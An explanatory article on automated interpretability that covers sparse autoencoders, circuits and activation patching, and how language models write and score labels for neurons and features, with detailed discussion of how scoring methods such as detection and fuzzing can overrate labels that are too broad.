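# Automated interpretability agents and whether machine-generated explanations accumulate into knowledge

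## What is a machine-generated explanation of a neural network?

Automated interpretability is the use of software, today mostly language models, to explain how other neural networks work inside. It grew out of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to trace a network's behaviour to the computations within it. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets the parameters, often billions of them, and nobody knows in advance what each will do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes an interpretability gap between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it.

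For most of the field's history, researchers wrote explanations of neural networks by hand. Now language models write short descriptions of a network's internal parts, search algorithms identify the parts responsible for a given behaviour, and AI agents run experiments and report on them. The outputs of all three count as machine-generated explanations, but they contain very different claims.

### Neurons, attention heads and features

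A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. Those lists pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude, the main parts of each layer are attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention heads move information between positions in the text. For each token, a head computes a weight for every token up to that point and copies in information from the tokens with the largest weights. The MLP transforms the numbers at each position separately. Heads and MLPs both add their output to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers take as input.

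Each MLP contains many neurons. A neuron produces one number for each token, called its activation. "Activation" also refers to the activity of larger parts, such as a head or a whole layer. Neurons, heads and MLPs are a model's components. They are part of its design, and anyone can identify them by layer and number. For example, head 9.9 is head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero.

One way to explain a model is to go through its neurons, find the texts that make each one most active and write down what those texts have in common. This works for some neurons, but others, which researchers call polysemantic, are active in contexts with no visible connection. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron in a classic vision model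 responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

A common explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. A layer whose activity has *d* dimensions can hold only *d* directions (fixed patterns across many neurons) at right angles to one another, but far more that are nearly at right angles. If a model has many more things to represent than it has neurons, it can give each thing its own direction, with a little interference between them, and every neuron then takes part in many patterns. Barez and colleagues call this a hypothesis, and cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for each thing to have its own.

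A feature is a direction that researchers treat as one unit of meaning. The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rewrite a model's activity as a sum of a few features from a large set:

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + αₘφₘ

Here h is the model's activity at one token, each φ is the direction of one feature, and each α measures how strongly that feature is present. For any token, most α values are zero. A personal summary of *Towards Monosemanticity*, an early paper on the method, describes how one layer of the autoencoder expands h into a much longer list of α values and a second layer adds the matching directions together to reconstruct h. Training penalises both poor reconstruction and too much activity in the list. Without the second penalty, the sum could involve thousands of features at every token, too many for anyone to interpret.

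The full set of features from one trained autoencoder is called its dictionary. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to a single-layer transformer and, according to Anthropic's announcement of the paper, decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, May 2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model, and the largest dictionary trained had 34 million features. Willison's post of the same title lists some of the entries, each an index number with a short phrase. For example, 34M/19415708 is "sarcastic praise".

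Extracting a direction does not show that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues call a direction a feature only if it tracks a concept and changing it also changes the model's behaviour. They warn that many extracted features may fail the second requirement. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that a dictionary is one of several ways to decompose the same model activity.

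### Circuits and activation patching

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that carries out a particular behaviour. Some researchers build circuits from features instead of components. The best-known example comes from Wang and colleagues' study of how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", and the task is called indirect object identification (IOI).

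*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) summarises how the circuit works. Some early heads respond to the second "John" as a repeat of the first. Their signal reaches a group of later heads, which steer attention away from "John" at the end of the sentence. The "name mover" heads, including 9.9, then put most of their attention on the remaining name and copy it to the output. Two further heads lower the probability of the right name, perhaps to limit overconfidence. The summary covers 18 heads in six groups, while *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) gives the full circuit as 26 heads.

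Evidence for a claim like this comes largely from activation patching. The researcher runs the model on a second prompt and saves one component's activity. Then the researcher reruns the original prompt, replaces that component's activity with the saved version, and lets the rest of the model compute as usual to see how the output changes.

Khan and colleagues give an example small enough to follow by hand. At each position, their two-layer model outputs the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. For the input c, x, a, it outputs 0, 1/2 and 1/3. In its two-component circuit, the MLP in layer 0 marks whether each token is an x, and head 2 in layer 1 averages those marks over the sequence so far. If this account is right, overwriting the MLP's output at the x with its output for a c should make the model answer as though it had read c, c, a, which gives 0 at every position. An AI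 agent ran this kind of test on the model and measured an effect of about 0.97, and 0.99 for the reverse swap, on a normalised scale where 1 is a complete switch.

Results are usually harder to interpret. When a patch changes nothing, the component may be irrelevant, or both prompts may have produced the same activity in it, so Haklay and colleagues tell their agent to try several different second prompts. A large effect shows that the component matters, but Hu and colleagues stress that the same effect can fit several accounts of what the component does. Other parts of a model can also compensate for a disabled head, so the measured change includes their response.

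### What the machines produce

Researchers turned to automation because explaining networks by hand takes too long. A person who spent one minute on each feature in a dictionary of 34 million would need more than 280 years of full-time work, and that would cover only one dictionary of one model. There are fewer circuits than features, but each takes far more work to explain. Haklay and colleagues note that circuit studies have typically taken several researchers a substantial amount of time. The IOI study is detailed but covers only one sentence pattern in one small model.

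The easiest explanation to produce is a label, a short natural-language description of one feature or component. Labels usually come from a one-shot pipeline, a fixed procedure in which a language model reads prepared evidence once and writes an explanation. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the version that an OpenAI team published in 2023. The team ran 50,000 text samples through an older model, GPT-2 XL, and kept the 20 that made a given neuron most active. GPT-4 read those samples and wrote down what the neuron seemed to respond to. Another language model then tested the explanation by using it to predict the neuron's activity. Singh, Hsu and colleagues applied a similar pipeline to features of BERT, a language model from 2018, and one of the resulting labels was, in full, "professional sports teams". This label describes the kind of text that activates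 the feature but not what the rest of the model does with it, although the researchers also found that the feature weighed heavily in a classifier that sorted news stories by topic.

Search algorithms such as ACDC produce circuits. ACDC starts with the graph of all the connections in a model, uses interventions to test which ones matter for the behaviour in question, and removes the rest. The result is a list of components and the links between them. For the letter-counting model, a successful search would return a single link, from the MLP in layer 0 to head 2 in layer 1. It would not mention the letter x, marking or averaging. Khan and colleagues observe that finding circuits has become steadily more automatic, while explaining them remains largely manual.

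An interpretability agent is a language model that chooses, runs and interprets its own experiments on another model over several rounds. An early one, MAIA, worked mainly on image models. It could generate or edit pictures, measure how a neuron responded and decide what to try next. Haklay and colleagues built theirs on Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, and one of its assignments was attention head 9.9 of the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit. In the initial data, the head's attention weight on the name "Joseph" was 0.81 in a sentence where Gregory was the giver. From this and similar cases the agent drew up five hypotheses, including that the head finds the recipient after verbs of giving and that it merely favours names early in the sentence. To distinguish between the hypotheses, it wrote new prompts that used different verbs, changed the order of the names or included three people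 instead of two.

In its final report of a couple of hundred words, the agent wrote that the head puts between 0.7 and 0.95 of its weight on the person who is not acting, that disabling it lowers the probability of the right name by 0.08 to 0.16, and that it works only for human names and fails for companies and celestial bodies. These claims give much more information than a label or a bare circuit, and a sceptical reader could check each one. The agent also wrote that the head's specialisation "makes evolutionary sense", which none of the experiments could support. The report's broad agreement with the human account is also weaker support than it looks, because Claude Opus 4.1 could recite the published IOI circuit from memory.

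A longer explanation can be wrong in more places, and its wording may not show where. Khan and colleagues give an example from the letter-counting model, where the correct answer is known because the researchers built the model from a written program. One machine-written description is right that head 2 in layer 1 computes the running fraction of x tokens, but wrong that it does so by giving extra weight to the positions that hold an x. The head weights all positions so far equally.

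### Catalogue and cumulative knowledge

Machines can now produce such explanations in very large numbers, but having more of them does not necessarily mean that anyone understands the model better. They may form only a catalogue, a collection of findings that each describe one object and need not bear on one another. Findings become cumulative knowledge when later work can rely on them, correct them and combine them to predict cases not yet examined. Researchers can test for this by checking whether someone can later use a finding to predict something new without redoing the work.

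The distinction follows a concern in recent papers. Hu and colleagues ask how "local interpretability findings" could become cumulative knowledge of mechanisms, and *From Observation to Insight* (2026) ties scientific discovery to explanatory mechanisms that people can reuse, not only to successful prediction. Prediction is still a good first test because it is hard to fake, and some findings support more predictions than others. If the label "professional sports teams" is accurate, a researcher can use it to predict that a new article about a basketball club will activate that feature, but not to predict anything about the next feature in the dictionary. The correct account of the letter-counting head supports more predictions, because a researcher who knows that the head averages over all positions equally can work out its weights for any sequence, including untested ones. A researcher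 who trusted the faulty description would get those weights wrong for almost any sequence that mixes x with other letters, and would discover the error only by running the experiment again.

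## How does a language model write and score a label for a feature?

A feature fires on a token when its activation there is above zero. A label implies which tokens the feature should fire on, so anyone can test it. In 2023 the OpenAI team that labelled the neurons of GPT-2 XL automated this test, and most later pipelines are variations on that procedure. The same steps apply to sparse autoencoder features.

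### Simulating activations from a label

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 both to write labels for neurons and to test them. To write a label, GPT-4 read texts that showed the neuron's activation at each token. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the team chose the texts that activated the neuron most because they led to better labels than random texts did. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* gives one example of a label, "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment".

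The wording of the prompt also affects the label. In *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 five prompts to explain the same neuron. One prompt produced "phrases implying successful achievement or performance" and another produced "verbs followed by adverbs or prepositions".

GPT-4 then acted as scorer. It received the label and some texts, without the real activations, and estimated how active the neuron would be at every token. Researchers call this step simulation. The scorer knows nothing about the neuron except its label, so a good label should make the estimates rise and fall with the real activations. The simulation score is the correlation between the two:

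r = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(aᵢ − ā) / √[ Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² · Σ(aᵢ − ā)² ]

Here aᵢ is the real activation at token i, sᵢ is the simulated one, and ā and s̄ are their averages. A score of 1 means the simulated values follow the real ones exactly, up to a change of scale. A score near 0 means the label didn't help predict the real activations.

Correlation was a cheaper stand-in for a test that the team trusted more. In that test, called ablation scoring, the researchers overwrite the neuron's activations with the simulated ones while GPT-2 XL is running and measure how far its predictions move:

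ablation score = 1 − E[JSD(output with simulated activations, normal output)] / E[JSD(output with the neuron held at its average, normal output)]

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and E is the average over texts. The score is 1 if the model predicts exactly as before, and 0 if the simulation does no better than a constant. Atkinson and Feucht report that the team found correlation a reasonable proxy and mostly used that. A label might also predict activations well through some code that makes no sense to a reader, so the team checked with human raters, who preferred the labels with higher scores.

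A neuron may fire so rarely that a random sample of text contains almost no examples of it firing. The team therefore also reported "top-and-random" scores, which are calculated on a mix of the most activating texts and random ones. *Explainer AutoInterpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats* describes an experiment on directions in the residual stream where the labels were good enough to separate highly activating passages from random ones, but did not explain which tokens within a passage were more active than others. A label can therefore get a fair score on such a mix by identifying only the general subject of a passage.

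The team ran the procedure on all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. OpenAI reported in its announcement that the vast majority of labels scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had labels scoring at least 0.8, and OpenAI described most of these neurons as "not very interesting". In layer 10, the average top-and-random score for neurons was 0.147. The team then searched the same layer for directions that were easy to explain, and the average for those directions was 0.718. Only about 1.5% of single neurons scored higher. This was an early sign that the low scores came partly from labeling single neurons, and later work mostly labels the features of sparse autoencoders instead.

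GPT-4's labels were worse than those paid contractors wrote as a human baseline, and GPT-4 was also worse than people at simulating activations. Scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its label based on how the neuron responded to them. Later interpretability agents extended this loop into series of experiments. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) found high error rates even among the highest-confidence labels.

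The labels were often too broad. The paper credits Leo Gao with first noticing this problem and with discovering a "don't stop" neuron. A feature of the same kind later became a standard example of how a score can mislead.

### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation requires predicting a feature's activation at every token, but a sparse autoencoder's features are inactive on almost all tokens, so the main thing to predict is whether a feature fires at all. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) therefore treat a label as a classifier that should separate texts on which the feature fires from texts on which it does not. The paper, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, introduced several scores based on this principle, and two of them, detection and fuzzing, have become common.

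In detection, the scorer reads the label and five short texts in random order. For each text, it outputs 1 if it predicts that the feature fires anywhere in the text, and 0 otherwise. It does not have to identify where the feature fires.

Fuzzing tests the label at the level of words. Markers surround certain tokens in each text, and the scorer decides whether every marked token fits the label. The published prompt uses a label about positions in American football. In one sample sentence, the markers correctly surround "tight end", just before a player's name. In another, they surround "about" and "men", which don't fit the label even though the sentence is about football coaches. EleutherAI, the research group behind the method, wrote in a July 2024 post that it made the wrong examples by taking texts on which the feature fires and marking random tokens where it does not.

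The same label can score very differently depending on the scoring method. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature labelled as verbs that link a subject to additional information. The label scored 0.9 on fuzzing, because the scorer could recognise a marked "is" as such a verb, but only 0.43 on detection. Such verbs occur in all kinds of text, so the label did little to help the scorer predict which texts would activate the feature. Another label, about web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. Recognising a marked web address is easy, but simulation required the scorer to work out which parts of the address the feature responded to.

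Both scores are much cheaper than simulation, because the scorer reads less text and returns one digit per example. Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 texts each, at 2024 prices:

| Method | Input tokens per feature | Cost with Llama 3.1 70B | Cost with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | $676 | $6,200 |
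| Simulation, all tokens at once | 104,900 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

The faster form of simulation requires the probabilities the scorer assigns to the tokens in its prompt, which the providers of the leading closed models did not supply. At the Llama prices, scoring labels for Anthropic's dictionary of 34 million features would cost about $200,000 by detection and about $6.4 million by token-by-token simulation. Paulo and colleagues estimate that writing the labels costs $200 per million features, so checking a label by detection costs about 29 times as much as writing it.

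Another score uses a small model to convert the label and the texts into vectors, and depends on whether the texts that make the feature fire lie closer to the label than the others do. It costs about $50 per 100,000 features but is a rough guide. When people rated how well 81 labels described the texts, the rank correlation between their ratings and the scores was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation, 0.59 for detection and 0.32 for the vector method.

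Labels written by Llama 3.1 70B for a dictionary of 131,000 features from Google's Gemma 2 9B model had a median fuzzing score of 0.76 and a median detection score of 0.74. Labels assigned to features at random scored 0.51 on both, about what guessing would score. Labels for individual neurons of the same model scored 0.62 on fuzzing and 0.59 on detection, even after the researchers kept only the 32 most active neurons at each token.

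The paper also reports scores for a baseline of 100 labels written by a person. These were level with the machine labels on fuzzing (0.75) and detection (0.74), but did better on simulation, scoring 0.36 against 0.29 for Llama and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The fuzzing and detection scores don't establish that machines had caught up with people, because these easier tests may not detect whatever made the human labels better.

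### The "don't stop" example

EleutherAI uses the example of a feature that fires on the word "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't". The feature comes from a 2024 paper by Gao and colleagues. The numbers below are illustrative.

Suppose the feature fires on "stop" only in those two contexts, and its label reads "the word stop". The scorer gets 50 texts on which the feature fires and 50 random texts on which it does not. One of the random texts contains "stop". Following the label, the scorer answers yes to all 50 firing texts and to that one random text, and no to the other 49. It is right on 99 of the 100 texts, so detection accuracy is 99%.

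Two further measures separate the kinds of error a label can cause:

- Precision is the share of the scorer's yes answers that are correct. Here it is 50 out of 51, or 98%.
- Recall is the share of the firing texts to which the scorer answers yes. Here it is 50 out of 50, or 100%.

If we replace the 50 random texts with 50 that all contain "stop" in other contexts, such as "bus stop" or "stop the car", the scorer answers yes to all 100 texts. Recall is still 100%, but precision and accuracy both drop to 50%, no better than random guessing. The feature, label and scorer are the same as before, so the drop comes entirely from changing the non-firing texts, which researchers call negatives.

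The choice of negatives can reverse the order of two labels. Suppose a second label is "the word stop after don't", and that 30 of the 50 firing texts contain "don't stop" while 20 contain "won't stop". This label is too narrow, so the scorer finds only the 30 "don't stop" texts, but it makes no false alarms. Precision is therefore 100%, recall is 60% and accuracy is 80% with either set of negatives. The broad label's accuracy is 99% with random negatives and 50% with negatives that contain "stop". A pipeline that generates several labels and keeps the one with the highest score would keep the broad label in the first case and the narrow label in the second.

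A high score on random negatives can also overstate how well a label will perform in use. The test contains equal numbers of firing and non-firing texts, but most features fire very rarely. Suppose this one fires in one text in 1,000, and "stop" appears in one non-firing text in 50, as it did in the first test. A million texts would then include 1,000 on which the feature fires and almost 20,000 others that contain "stop". The feature would fire on only about 5% of the texts that match the label, even though the label scored 99% on the test.

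Simulation has the same bias. EleutherAI points out that a simulator can mark every "stop" as active and still achieve a high correlation, because few of the scored texts contain the word in any other context. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that random negatives cannot be used to tell whether a feature responds to a word in general or only in a particular context, and they expect the problem to get worse as dictionaries grow and their features become more specific.

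One remedy is to use harder negatives. EleutherAI tried taking them from texts on which similar features fire, measuring similarity by the angle between the features' directions. But two similar features often fire on the same text, so some of these supposed negatives are really positives. Another approach is to have a language model write ten texts that should make the feature fire according to the label, and then check whether they do. For the label "the word stop", a sentence about a bus stop would expose the error. EleutherAI found that for a significant fraction of labels, the sentences did not activate the feature, although this may be partly because the model wrote poor sentences. This test also doesn't measure recall well, since the narrow label would pass even if none of the sentences contained "won't stop".

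The same scores are still in use. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) includes prompts for simulation, detection and fuzzing, and reports the last two as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example ranks above a randomly chosen negative one. AUC still depends on the negatives, because it compares the positives with whatever negatives the researcher supplies. According to the paper's subtitle, pipeline choices dominate the variation in scores.

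### Choosing the firing texts

The choice of firing texts also affects both the label and its score. Bills and colleagues showed the explainer only the texts with the highest activations. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen and colleagues, 2025) notes the same limitation in existing crowd-sourced studies, where people typically assess only the inputs with the highest activations.

The alternative is to sample across quantiles. Paulo and colleagues sort the texts that make a feature fire by how strongly it fires, divide them into ten equal groups and draw the same number from each. Their test set has ten texts from each group and 100 texts where the feature doesn't fire. The explainer writes the label from 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the firing tokens marked and their strengths listed. Excerpts this short make it hard to describe a feature that depends on a longer passage, and they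 left such features for later work.

The strongest examples can leave out part of what a feature responds to, as one of their features shows. Given only those examples, the explainer wrote a label about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. Examples from the whole range also included "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and the explainer added these to the label. The first label scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, and the second scored 0.95 and 0.93. The feature seems to respond at least partly to a string of letters, which the first label doesn't suggest.

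A wider sample can also produce a worse label. For another feature, the strongest examples led to a clear label about food and leftovers, which scored 0.89 on both tests. Examples from the whole range of activations led to a vague label about prepositions, articles and possessive words, which scored 0.57 and 0.54, barely above chance. The weak activations were apparently noise, or had some cause that the explainer could not identify.

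Labels written from the wider sample scored slightly higher on average. The median fuzzing score was 0.77 with quantile sampling and 0.73 with top examples only, and the detection scores were 0.74 and 0.72. Labels based on top examples were better at excluding texts where the feature doesn't fire but missed more of the texts where it fires weakly, so they had higher precision and lower recall. An evaluation that used only the strongest-firing texts would not have shown the lower recall.

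### Describing what a feature does to the output

Labels based only on the texts where a feature fires leave out what the feature does to the model's predictions. EleutherAI found a feature that fired on assorted function words and punctuation marks, with no pattern that the explainer could identify. The feature made gendered pronouns more likely, but the explainer could work this out only after seeing that the tokens the feature promoted most strongly were "her", "she" and "herself".

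Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, developed two ways to write labels from such evidence. The first, VocabProj, applies the model's own final step directly to the feature:

w = W_U · LayerNorm(v)

Here v is the feature's direction, LayerNorm is a rescaling that the model applies before its output, and W_U is the matrix that converts the model's final activity into a score for each token in its vocabulary. Computing w takes a single matrix multiplication, without running the model on any text. The largest entries of w belong to the tokens that the feature promotes, and the smallest to those it suppresses. The explainer reads the top and bottom 50 tokens and writes a label.

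The second method, TokenChange, is an intervention. The researchers run the model on 32 random snippets of text, run it again with the feature held at a high value, and record which tokens' scores change the most on average. Later layers respond to the altered feature, so the result includes indirect effects that VocabProj leaves out.

Input and output evidence can complement each other. One feature in the paper fires on sentences about competition in business and finance, and it promotes words about war. It takes both descriptions to suggest that the feature is for phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

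The researchers scored every label in two ways. For the input test, a language model reads the label and writes five sentences that should make the feature fire and five that should not. The label passes if the feature's average activation is higher on the first five. For the output test, the model under study continues open-ended prompts such as "I think" while the researchers amplify the feature, and they repeat this with two other features chosen at random. Another language model reads the label and the three sets of continuations and tries to pick the set that matches, which guessing would get right a third of the time.

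Across the models and feature types in the study, labels written from firing texts did better on the input test and labels written from output evidence did better on the output test, with gaps of up to 15–30%. Labels that combined all three sources of evidence were generally the best on both. But the best success rate on the output test was about 66% for features in the residual stream and 45–50% for features in MLP layers, so amplifying an MLP feature will often have effects that its label doesn't predict.

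The team also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features of Gemma 2 2B, using only labels that had passed both tests. The labels agreed in 41% of cases. In 23% they described different aspects that made sense together, in another 23% the output label was a more general version of the input label, and in 13% they had no clear relation. So a reader who sees only one label will often miss part of what the feature does, even when both labels pass their tests.

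Output evidence can also help with "dead" features, which never fire on the texts a researcher has collected and so give the usual pipeline no examples to work from. The team sampled these features from Gemma 2 2B and built prompts from the tokens that each one promotes or suppresses. The prompts activated 62% of the sampled residual-stream features and 9.1% of the MLP features, so many of the features could fire, but the collected texts had not activated them.

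The researchers describe the output test as fairly noisy. The input test is pass or fail, and any positive difference counts as a pass. The label "the word stop" would pass if just one of the five sentences contained "don't stop" and none of the neutral sentences did. VocabProj and TokenChange describe features only through the model's vocabulary, which does not suit features that track something like position in a text.

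Paulo and colleagues addressed the same problem with intervention scoring. They amplify a feature, generate text from the model, and measure how much more probability a scorer assigns to the label given this text than given text from the unmodified model. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this measure. A poor fuzzing score can therefore mean that the explainer looked at the inputs that activate the feature when it should have looked at the feature's effect on the output, and the feature may still have a simple description.

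### Training a model to write labels directly

For each new dictionary, the usual pipeline has to collect texts on which the features fire. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, trained a language model to label a feature from its direction alone, without using any such texts.

The model receives a fixed request for an explanation. At one chosen layer, the researchers add the feature's direction to the model's activity at several positions in the prompt:

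h′ = h + α · n̄ · v̂

Here h is the activity at one position, v̂ is the feature's direction scaled to length one, n̄ is the average size of the activity at those positions, and α, normally 0.2, sets the strength. The remaining layers process the altered activity, and the model writes a label. During training, the researchers adjust only the parts of the model after the insertion point, so the direction keeps its original meaning.

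The training labels come from Neuronpedia, a public website that collects features and explanations of them. The labels vary in quality. For one neuron of GPT-2 small, Neuronpedia lists four different labels, ranging from sports statistics to "Phrases saying what something is", and shows no score for any of them. Meng and colleagues therefore had a language model filter the labels. It kept a label only if the texts that made the feature fire shared a coherent pattern and the label was specific and fitted those texts consistently.

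A judge decides whether each new label agrees with the one on Neuronpedia. The best version used Gemma 3 27B and 48,000 training examples, and its labels agreed with Neuronpedia's for 52.3% of 1,000 features that it had not seen in training. The same model scored 1.6% without the training and 36.4% with 1,500 examples. Smaller models did much worse, and the 1B version stayed below 20% on the equivalent test at every layer tried. Without further training, the 27B version's labels also agreed with the reference for 64.4% of features in a second, smaller dictionary from the same layer.

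The trained model seems to have learned something more general than a list of labels. When the researchers inserted two directions at once, one labeled "love and enthusiasm" and one about coffee, the model wrote "love of coffee". But they selected this example and did not measure how often such combinations succeed.

The agreement figures apply to features that the older pipeline could already label well, because every test feature had passed the quality filter. They provide little evidence about obscure features, for which a new method would be most useful. Disagreement is also not always an error. For one feature, Neuronpedia's label refers to lasting and eternal states, while the new model wrote "forever", and the feature consistently activated most strongly on that word.

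Agreement can also be misleading, because the training labels and the reference labels come from the same kind of pipeline. If Neuronpedia described the "don't stop" feature as "the word stop" and the new model wrote "stop", the judge would count this as a success. Meng and colleagues warn that their model may inherit such errors, and advise against treating its labels as verified without an independent check. That check would require running the original model again on suitable texts, including some with "stop" in other contexts, and the method was meant to avoid those extra runs.

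## Does a high score show that a label is true?

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* independently tested OpenAI's labels for GPT-2 XL neurons in the year they came out. It tested only labels with a simulation score of at least 0.8, which users would be most inclined to trust. It examined whether each neuron fired on the inputs that fitted its label and on no others, and whether changing neurons changed how the model handled the concept in their labels.

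### OpenAI's highest-scoring labels

Huang and colleagues drew 300 labels at random from the roughly 1,700 that met the threshold, and treated each one as a strict claim about firing:

a(q) > 0 if and only if q ∈ ⟦E⟧

Here a(q) is the neuron's activation on a word or phrase q, and ⟦E⟧ is the set of words and phrases that fit the label E. To look for items that fit the label but don't make the neuron fire, the researchers used GPT-3.5 to generate 20 words or phrases for each label and put each one in a sentence. To look for the opposite error, they searched a large corpus for tokens on which the neuron fired and used GPT-3.5 to classify whether those tokens fitted the label. They checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95% valid and removed the wrong or ambiguous ones.

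Average precision was 0.64, so the neurons stayed inactive on about a third of the items that fitted their labels. Average recall was 0.50, so the labels covered half of the items on which the neurons fired. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged 0.56. When the team paired labels with random neurons, F1 was 0.00, so the real labels carried information. Labels with higher simulation scores did not have higher F1 scores (the correlation was −0.1), but all 300 labels had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, which leaves little room for a correlation to appear.

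A neuron labelled "days of the week" did not fire on "Thursday" in a sentence about grocery shopping, but did fire in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Another, labelled "color-related words", responded to a sky in shades of violet and pink but not to a garden in shades of magenta.

Errors like these can escape simulation scoring because the score came from only ten texts, five with the neuron's highest activations and five random ones. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" and has the label "year 2000 and 2001". The mistake can show up only if one of the five random texts contains "2001". If a share p of all texts contain it, the chance of that is

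1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

If "2001" appears in one text in 1,000, the chance is about 0.5%. In the other 99.5% of cases, the label can get a perfect score even though half of what it covers is wrong.

Some of the measured error comes from the vagueness of English. The label "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" may or may not include question marks, and more than 30% of OpenAI's labels contain the phrase "related to". Interpreting such labels differently would change the error rates somewhat. The researchers suggest that explanations might be better written in a programming language, since a program either accepts an input or doesn't.

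The second test used activation patching. If a neuron represents the year in a prompt, replacing its activity on "The year after 2023 is" with its activity on "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001. The team built similar tasks on unit conversion, comparing dates, verb tense and capital cities. They ranked the neurons in each layer by how confidently GPT-4 had labelled them with the relevant concept, then patched the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on.

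On most tasks, patching these neurons had about as much effect as patching the same number of random ones. Patching neurons labelled as responding to numbers had more effect than patching random ones, but far less than patching neurons that the researchers had picked by measuring which ones were active on numbers. So the relevant neurons existed and could be found with simple measurements, but the labels were mostly not a way to find them.

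This result is partly evidence that neurons are poor units of explanation, a problem that even perfectly worded labels could not have fixed. The team found no task where patching a single neuron changed the answer in the expected way, and even in the first layer it took the best 20% of neurons to get 80% of the effect. Sparse autoencoder features are meant to be better units, but their labels can also be wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes a search through a dictionary of 131,000 features for the one that best solved each of a range of classification tasks. GPT-4o then labelled the selected features, and some of its labels were incorrect.

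### Scores that barely change when the label is wrong

Simulation with top-and-random texts is one of many ways to score a label. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, compared 18 metrics by writing each as a function of two lists. One list gives the neuron's activation on every input, and the other marks which inputs fit the label.

Their simplest example has six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron fires on the dogs and the cat, so the right label is "pet". "Animal" matches its recall of 1, because it covers every picture that activates the neuron, and "dog" matches its precision of 1, because the neuron fires on every dog. Only a measure that combines both kinds of error ranks "pet" above the other two. One is intersection over union, the number of inputs that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number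 that do either. It gives "pet" 1, "dog" 0.67 and "animal" 0.5.

The researchers turned this into two sanity checks. They start with a correct list of marks. In the first check they delete half of the marks at random, which imitates a label that is too narrow. In the second they add as many wrong marks as there are correct ones, which imitates a label that is too broad. A usable metric should fall each time, and the researchers asked only for a drop of more than 0.001. They ran the checks on vision and language models, and a metric passed if it fell for over 90% of neurons in every version of the test. These are some of the results for real neurons:

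| Metric | Neurons whose score fell with a too-narrow label | Neurons whose score fell with a too-broad label |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Correlation, top-and-random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Correlation, uniformly sampled inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |

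Five metrics passed: correlation on uniformly sampled inputs, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union, and the area under the precision-recall curve.

Most of the failures occur because neurons and features fire rarely. Suppose a feature fires on 1,000 of a million texts, and a broad label fits those 1,000 and another 1,000 besides. The error lowers precision to 0.5 and F1 to 0.67. But it lowers balanced accuracy only to 0.9995, because that metric averages the share of firing texts the label gets right (100%) and the share of non-firing texts it gets right (998,000 out of 999,000).

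Detection scores usually come from equal numbers of firing texts and random non-firing texts, so they estimate balanced accuracy. They can therefore be high for a label that is too broad, such as "the word stop" for a "don't stop" feature. Small samples make this problem worse. Even after a perfect score on a test with 50 random non-firing texts, the true false-alarm rate could be almost 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. In that worst case, precision in ordinary text would be below 2% for a feature that fires in one text in 1,000.

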